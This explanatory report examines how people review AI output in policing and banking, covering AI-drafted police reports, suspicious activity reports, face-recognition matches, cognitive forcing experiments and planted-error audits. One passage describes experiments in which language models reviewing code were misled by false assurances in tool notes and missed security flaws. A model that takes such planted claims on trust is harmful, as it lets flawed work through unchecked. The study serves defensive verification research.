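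A similar concern has arisen in Britain. Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, provided nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data, according to the IOPC (2026). The IOPC is investigating a detective who allegedly entered such data and used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions. A policy decision records a choice about how to run an investigation and the reasons for it. If the allegation is true, a supervisor reviewing that record might have read reasons that the detective never had.

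The force's condition, which protected confidential data, was also difficult to apply because most reports on a criminal investigation contain operational or personal information. Officers could have read the guidance either as permission to draft reports with AI or as a ban on using it for most of their reports.

### Disclosure, drafts and refusals

California law requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft. With the disclosure, a defence lawyer knows to ask how the report was written, and can use the draft to see whether a disputed sentence came from the software or the officer.

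If the AI draft isn't saved, an officer can blame the software for a false sentence and nobody can check whether that is true. Supervisors could also use saved drafts to see how much officers change. If an officer signed 190 of 200 drafts without altering a word, a supervisor would have reason to compare some of them with the recordings. The number alone wouldn't prove careless review, because the drafts might have been good.

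Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept police reports drafted with AI. They have strong reason to be cautious, because an officer who signs a report vouches for all of it. Coleman warns in *Shadow AI risks in policing*, an opinion article for a police trade site, that one unverified AI sentence could undermine a prosecution or permanently damage an officer's credibility. Lost credibility could then weaken other cases that depend on that officer's word.

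A refusal works only if prosecutors know that AI was involved. Coleman writes that officers may be quietly using public chatbots to draft reports and summarise interviews. The police chief of Menlo Park, California, told Police1 of early concerns about officers "freelancing" with AI tools, and his department was considering a more secure alternative. A ban might push some officers towards tools that keep no record for the police. The use of Copilot in West Midlands was already unauthorised and came to light only after journalists, MPs and inspectors had examined the report.

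Discipline alone could make officers more likely to conceal their use of AI, because those who expect dismissal for an honest mistake have a reason not to mention it. Reviewers would then not know that AI was used, which is the most useful warning they could have. In October 2026 the IOPC asked police chiefs to train officers to apply AI in practice, beyond awareness of the systems and the conditions of use. It also knew of misconduct investigations that forces had handled without referring them, so its own two cases understate the total.

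### Drafting suspicious activity reports

A SAR includes a narrative that explains who did what and why the bank suspects a crime. In the Leeds hair salon case, a language model could draft this narrative from the investigator's notes and the account records.

Some of this text is easier to check than a police report. Software can compare every amount, date and account number in the draft with the bank's ledger, so it could catch a £9,500 deposit written as £95,000. It couldn't as easily check a claim such as "the owner structured the deposits to avoid detection". The ledger shows one large cash deposit and a transfer two days later, but not the owner's intention. An investigator has to decide whether the evidence supports the word "structured" or whether the model used it because such reports often do.

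Small error rates matter at the volumes that banks handle. Suppose each narrative contains 20 factual claims and a hypothetical 1 percent of claims are wrong after review. If the errors are independent, about 180 of every 1,000 reports will contain at least one. Allam's 4 percent hallucination rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from open-source research, so it is weak evidence about SARs.

Later checks on a SAR are also weaker than those on a police report in a criminal case. The FIU usually starts from what the bank has sent, and the customer can't correct a report that is kept secret from them. A police report may eventually reach a defence lawyer who has the recording and a motive to find mistakes. The bank's investigator may be the last person to compare the SAR narrative with the full account history.

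### Fewer omissions and more time

People also write bad reports without these tools. Officers forget remarks, and tired analysts leave out transactions. A draft based on a full transcript may include a threat that the officer had forgotten, and a SAR tool can flag a missing date or beneficiary. People can also make mistakes when they summarize AI errors. Jacques writes that Cooke found the chief constable himself had compiled the false intelligence with AI, but Cooke's letter contains no such finding.

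The right comparison is therefore between the errors, including omissions, left in a reviewed AI draft and those in a report written by a person. An AI draft might include words that the officer forgot but omit things that the officer saw. Officers reviewing a draft that looks complete may only check what it says, without recalling the whole event as they would have to when writing from scratch.

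Claims that AI drafting saves time also need care, because some of the saving may come from skipped checks. Suppose an officer takes 40 minutes to write a report by hand. With a tool, the officer spends five minutes reading the draft, and checking it properly against the recording would take another 25. The officer would save ten minutes by doing both, or 35 by skipping the check. A trial that timed officers without counting the errors in their signed reports could therefore make the least careful reviewers look the most successful.

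If a department did save ten minutes on each of 12,000 reports a year, it would gain 2,000 hours, more than one full-time officer works in a year. It could use those hours for checks that draw on new information, such as visiting a witness or asking the salon for its invoices. As with automatic closure, this would happen only if managers set the hours aside for that work.

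## Which kinds of review work and how to measure them

Researchers have tested several methods to help reviewers catch more errors, mostly with online volunteers. The studies of fingerprint examiners and crime analysts looked at how these professionals use a tool's output, but neither tested a method for catching more errors. A police force or bank that adopts one of these methods therefore needs to measure whether it works for its own staff.

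### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to give, but wrong output still influenced Skitka's students and Fysh and Bindemann's participants after they were warned. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which steps built into the decision, such as checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

Instructions don't reliably help language models either. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. Telling the models to treat the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on one set of code, but the gain disappeared on new code.

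Training is more useful when staff lack specific knowledge, such as the rule that a face match doesn't count as evidence of identification. It would probably help less when an officer knows the rule but sees a likeness because the software suggested one.

### Explanations

An explanation shows why a tool gave its answer, for example by listing the payments that raised a customer's risk score. It is meant to help the reviewer notice faulty reasoning, but it can also increase over-reliance. Reading every explanation closely takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of the tool's competence. The mere presence of an explanation can then make the tool look competent.

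Explanations seem to help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they did this.

Suppose a screening tool recommends closing a sanctions alert because the listed man was born in 1971 and the customer in 1983. An analyst can check both dates in seconds. If a monitoring tool labels the Leeds salon's deposits "consistent with seasonal trade", the analyst has to do most of the investigation to check this. If face recognition software highlights the eyes and nose in two photographs, the officer still has no evidence beyond the photographs. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers for explanations that link to a record the reviewer can open.

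### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. In the most direct version, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, so the machine's answer can't anchor it. A supervisor can later see whether the reviewer changed that first judgement.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea on 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

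| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs helped, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without the AI. The designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. It also can't show how much harm the explanations did, because no group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations.

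Forcing may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, but by only one point overall, which implies a drop of about five points on the other meals. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would reduce the total number of right answers with a tool that is wrong only once in 100 cases. Police might still accept that for face matches, where a wrong approval can put an innocent person in custody.

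Staff opinion is a poor guide to choosing a design. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. One measure was whether participants picked both the right ingredient to replace and the right replacement when the AI was wrong. On that measure, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later studies are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of them with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither.

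The group that examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than the group with what-if questions, but no group differed clearly from the one with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks reversed the four groups' accuracy ranking. In that analysis, the odds of being right for people who examined assumptions were less than half the odds for people with no questions. A coding mistake could explain the reversal, in which case the questions may have helped, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

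*AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Judging that risk resembles reviewing a police risk score much more than picking an ingredient does, so this failure should count for more than the success with meals.

A detective can assess a suspect before seeing a risk score, and a bank analyst can read an account history before seeing the tool's recommendation. But in a face search, the operator cannot look through 19 million custody photographs first, and can only record what the image shows before seeing the software's results.

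### Controlling the order of information

Forensic scientists have a method for this called linear sequential unmasking. Itiel Dror, who ran the fingerprint experiment with Wertheim, was among the researchers who proposed it. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may mistakenly see its features in a smudge. The examiner can revise the first description later, but has to record the change and the reason for it.

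Police could adapt the method to face searches:

1. The operator studies the CCTV image alone and records the person's apparent age, visible features and whether the image is clear enough to compare.
2. The operator sees the candidates in random order, without scores, names or criminal records, and compares each with that description.
3. The operator records a conclusion and only then sees the scores.
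4. The investigator receives the conclusion and looks for evidence that doesn't depend on appearance.

If an officer had written down the burglar's apparent age and lack of a beard before seeing Alvi Choudhury's photograph, the officer could not have approved the match without first explaining the differences that Choudhury later described.

The fingerprint experiment found that the order of the list influenced examiners, which is a reason to hide the ranking, but it did not show that hiding the ranking works. Hiding it also has a drawback, because the top candidate is the most likely to be right and an operator who doesn't know which one it is must study all 20 equally closely.

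Someone also has to control what the operator sees, which is difficult in a small unit where one person requests the search, runs it and investigates the result. The blind-first test on Bitcoin transactions showed that hiding a score from the last reviewer isn't enough if the score has already shaped the evidence.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds most when they don't know what the first one decided. In British policing, however, the investigating officer receives a match that the operator has already confirmed, according to the *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggested that a colleague's verdict may influence the officer as much as the software's does.

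A force could make the second review blind by sending another trained operator the same candidates in a different order, without saying which one the first operator chose. If the second operator picked someone else or nobody, the force would know the match was doubtful.

A second review of every face match would take little time. A police force that confirmed 500 matches a year and spent ten minutes on each second review would need about 83 extra hours a year. But the hypothetical bank whose 20 analysts handle 1,200 alerts a day would need another 20 analysts to review every alert twice. It could instead send a random sample of alerts for blind review, along with any decision to close a customer's account.

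Blind review protects against one person's carelessness or poor judgement, but not against a close resemblance, which can mislead both reviewers.

### Corroboration checklists

A checklist can make an investigator look for other evidence before acting on a match. A box marked "corroboration obtained" wouldn't achieve much, because an officer could tick it after looking at the photographs again. A better form would require written answers and the supporting records:

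- What connects this person to the crime, apart from their appearance?
- Where did that evidence come from, and does any of it depend on the match?
- How likely would police be to find the same evidence against an innocent lookalike?
- Which record could clear this person, and has anyone checked it?

The main costs are time and delay, so a force would need an exception for cases where waiting would put someone in danger.

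Checklists can also give false reassurance. In Liu and Gao's preliminary test on 30 pairs of programs, each with a flawed version and a fixed one, the model judged ten pairs correctly without help. When given the analysis tool's findings as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it called more programs safe after working through the list.

Checking each claim separately worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, Liu and Gao had a model verify each of the tool's notes in a separate step and then showed it which notes had failed. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance. These results come from software checking code, so they are weak evidence about detectives. A police force could test this approach by having an officer verify each claim in an AI-written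 report before reading its conclusion.

### Why agreement rates say little

The easiest measure is how often reviewers agree with a tool or override it. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Outputs rejected | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Second reviewer | 50 | 3 | 47 |

If a tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, two reviewers could each override it 5 percent of the time, yet one could catch 90 percent of its mistakes and the other only 6 percent, hardly better than rejecting outputs at random. The override rate also depends on the tool. If a new version made only ten mistakes in 1,000, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall from 5 to 1 percent, which a manager could mistake for complacency.

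An override rate can still show that reviewers are missing errors. If independent tests show that a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers reject only 2 percent of its outputs, they catch at most 40 percent of its mistakes. Time stamps are also useful, since an analyst who approves a report in four seconds hasn't opened the bank statements. Neither measure shows how many errors a careful reviewer catches.

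### Planting known errors

A seeded test measures this directly. The organisation mixes outputs it knows are wrong into ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers reject.

Airport security has long used this method, under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, a message explains that it was artificial; if not, the system records the miss and informs the screener. Managers learn how well screeners perform in normal work, and screeners get practice spotting weapons they would otherwise hardly ever see.

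Each kind of unit would need its own planted errors. To test face searches, a police force could use an image from a solved case, remove the offender's photograph from a test copy of the database, and see whether the operator rejects everyone the software returns. A bank could create a fictional customer who is laundering money and have the tool recommend closing the alert on them. An intelligence unit could insert a false date into an AI-written summary, or make an agent follow the wrong Peter Hale at its second step.

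Planted errors can hurt people if they stay in a case after the review. The software has to reveal and remove each one as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone can request an arrest, file a SAR or add the claim to an intelligence database. The unit should also keep a separate log of planted errors so that nobody later mistakes a test for a real lead.

The errors in the test should resemble those the tool makes, because staff will catch obvious ones and the test will overstate how well they review. The tool's past mistakes are a good source. The test should include both false reassurances and false accusations. In Liu and Gao's experiments, false assurances that code was safe reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Recommendations to close alerts could affect bank analysts in the same way.

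Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because staff who often see them become more alert than usual. An analyst who reviews 60 alerts a day for 200 days handles 12,000 a year, so 50 planted errors would be only one alert in 240. Face search operators handle fewer cases, so a police force may have to combine results from several operators or run the test for longer.

### What the results can show

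Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 80 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. If p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96, the Wilson method gives this 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 errors in a test, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 67 to 89 percent. If the tool makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss about 40 of them, but could plausibly miss from 22 to 66.

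That is too imprecise to rank staff. A colleague who caught 45 of 50 might be better or might have been lucky. Combined results are more reliable. If 20 analysts each reviewed 50 planted errors and caught 80 percent overall, the interval would be about 77 to 82 percent, or slightly wider if some analysts were much better than others.

The organisation must also include outputs that it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose the reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors also rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs with 200 mistakes, that reviewer stops 160 mistakes but also rejects 490 correct outputs, so about three-quarters of the rejections are wrong.

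To compare remedies, a bank could randomly assign half its analysts to record a judgement before seeing the tool's recommendation. After several months, it could compare the two groups' detection rates, wrong rejections and time per case.

Blind double review can also help estimate missed errors, without planting any. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 real errors in a set of reports, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a detection rate of 75 percent. If 30 is 75 percent of the total, the reports contain about 40 errors. The two reviewers found 36 between them, so they probably missed about four. The number missed is likely to be higher than this estimate, because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

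### What police forces measure now

Police forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1 percent of their retrospective face search records. In November 2026 the police inspectorate published figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council on how many do so, which LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* sets out:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
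| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1 percent | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Auditor could not access the Police National Database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The numbers add up to 43, the number of local forces in England and Wales. Twelve forces appear to have audited at least as many files as required. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done so too, but they haven't shown it.

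Even full compliance with the audit requirements would reveal little in a small force. Biometric Update reports that several forces made fewer than 1,000 search requests in a year, while two made more than 25,000 each. A force with 1,000 searches would audit ten. If one file in 20 contained a serious mistake, a sample of ten would include none of the flawed files about 60 percent of the time. The inspectorate wants officials to review the audit requirements by the end of June 2027 and police chiefs to specify by the end of 2027 what information forces must collect about their searches. It singled out West Yorkshire's software for managing and analysing face search cases as effective.

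The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has also audited police use of face recognition. By August 2026 it had completed five audits and made 107 recommendations, according to its *Facial recognition in policing*. Compliance was generally better for live searches than for retrospective ones. Areas that needed urgent attention included senior oversight, staff training, record keeping and checks of the systems' accuracy.

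The forces accepted 93 of the recommendations in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective search because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles.

The ICO then audited the Metropolitan Police and made 18 recommendations on retrospective search, three of them urgent. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from oversight of these searches. The ICO still rated the arrangements "reasonable" overall, because the force had procedures that supported compliance with data protection law.

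The ICO bases that rating on whether a force has lawful and adequate procedures, not on how well its officers reject false matches. A force could have good policies, trained staff and complete records while its officers approved most of the false matches they saw. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also calls for all forces to test routinely for bias. Forces could plant errors in those tests, using faces from different demographic groups, to find out whether officers reduce the software's bias or add to it.

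### What a case record must hold

Kathryn Stone, the HMICFRS inspector who spoke for its report, said that forces must be able to show that decisions are "still subject to human judgment". An officer's name and a tick beside "approved" wouldn't show that. Big Brother Watch says that some forces don't log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

For an outsider to work out who decided and on what basis, the record needs to include:

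- the original image, data or question, with the name of the person who requested the search and the reason
- the tool's version and settings, including any threshold, and the databases it searched
- everything the tool returned, such as the full candidate list, the first draft of a report or an agent's log, including failed searches
- who reviewed the output, when, for how long, and what they already knew
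- what each reviewer concluded before and after seeing the machine's answer or a colleague's
- the evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's output, where it came from, and anything that pointed the other way
- who made the final decision, with reasons in their own words
- what happened afterwards, including any later discovery that the lead was wrong.

The Fargo detective would have learned from the first item that West Fargo had searched only the identity card. Time stamps matter because, after an arrest, an officer can write a convincing reason that played no part in the decision.

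A supervisor could test the record of a decision by removing the conclusion and giving the rest to a colleague. If the colleague can't tell what evidence the decision depended on, a court or bank examiner probably couldn't either.

Keeping this information creates a privacy problem, because a full candidate list includes innocent people who merely resemble a suspect. The ICO couldn't confirm that Metropolitan Police investigators followed the rules on how long to keep the images they search with. A force could store a reference number and score for each rejected candidate instead of another copy of the photograph, restrict who can look up the numbers, and set a date for deleting them. But if the force deletes the original custody photograph in the meantime, a defence lawyer may no longer be able to see who else the software suggested.
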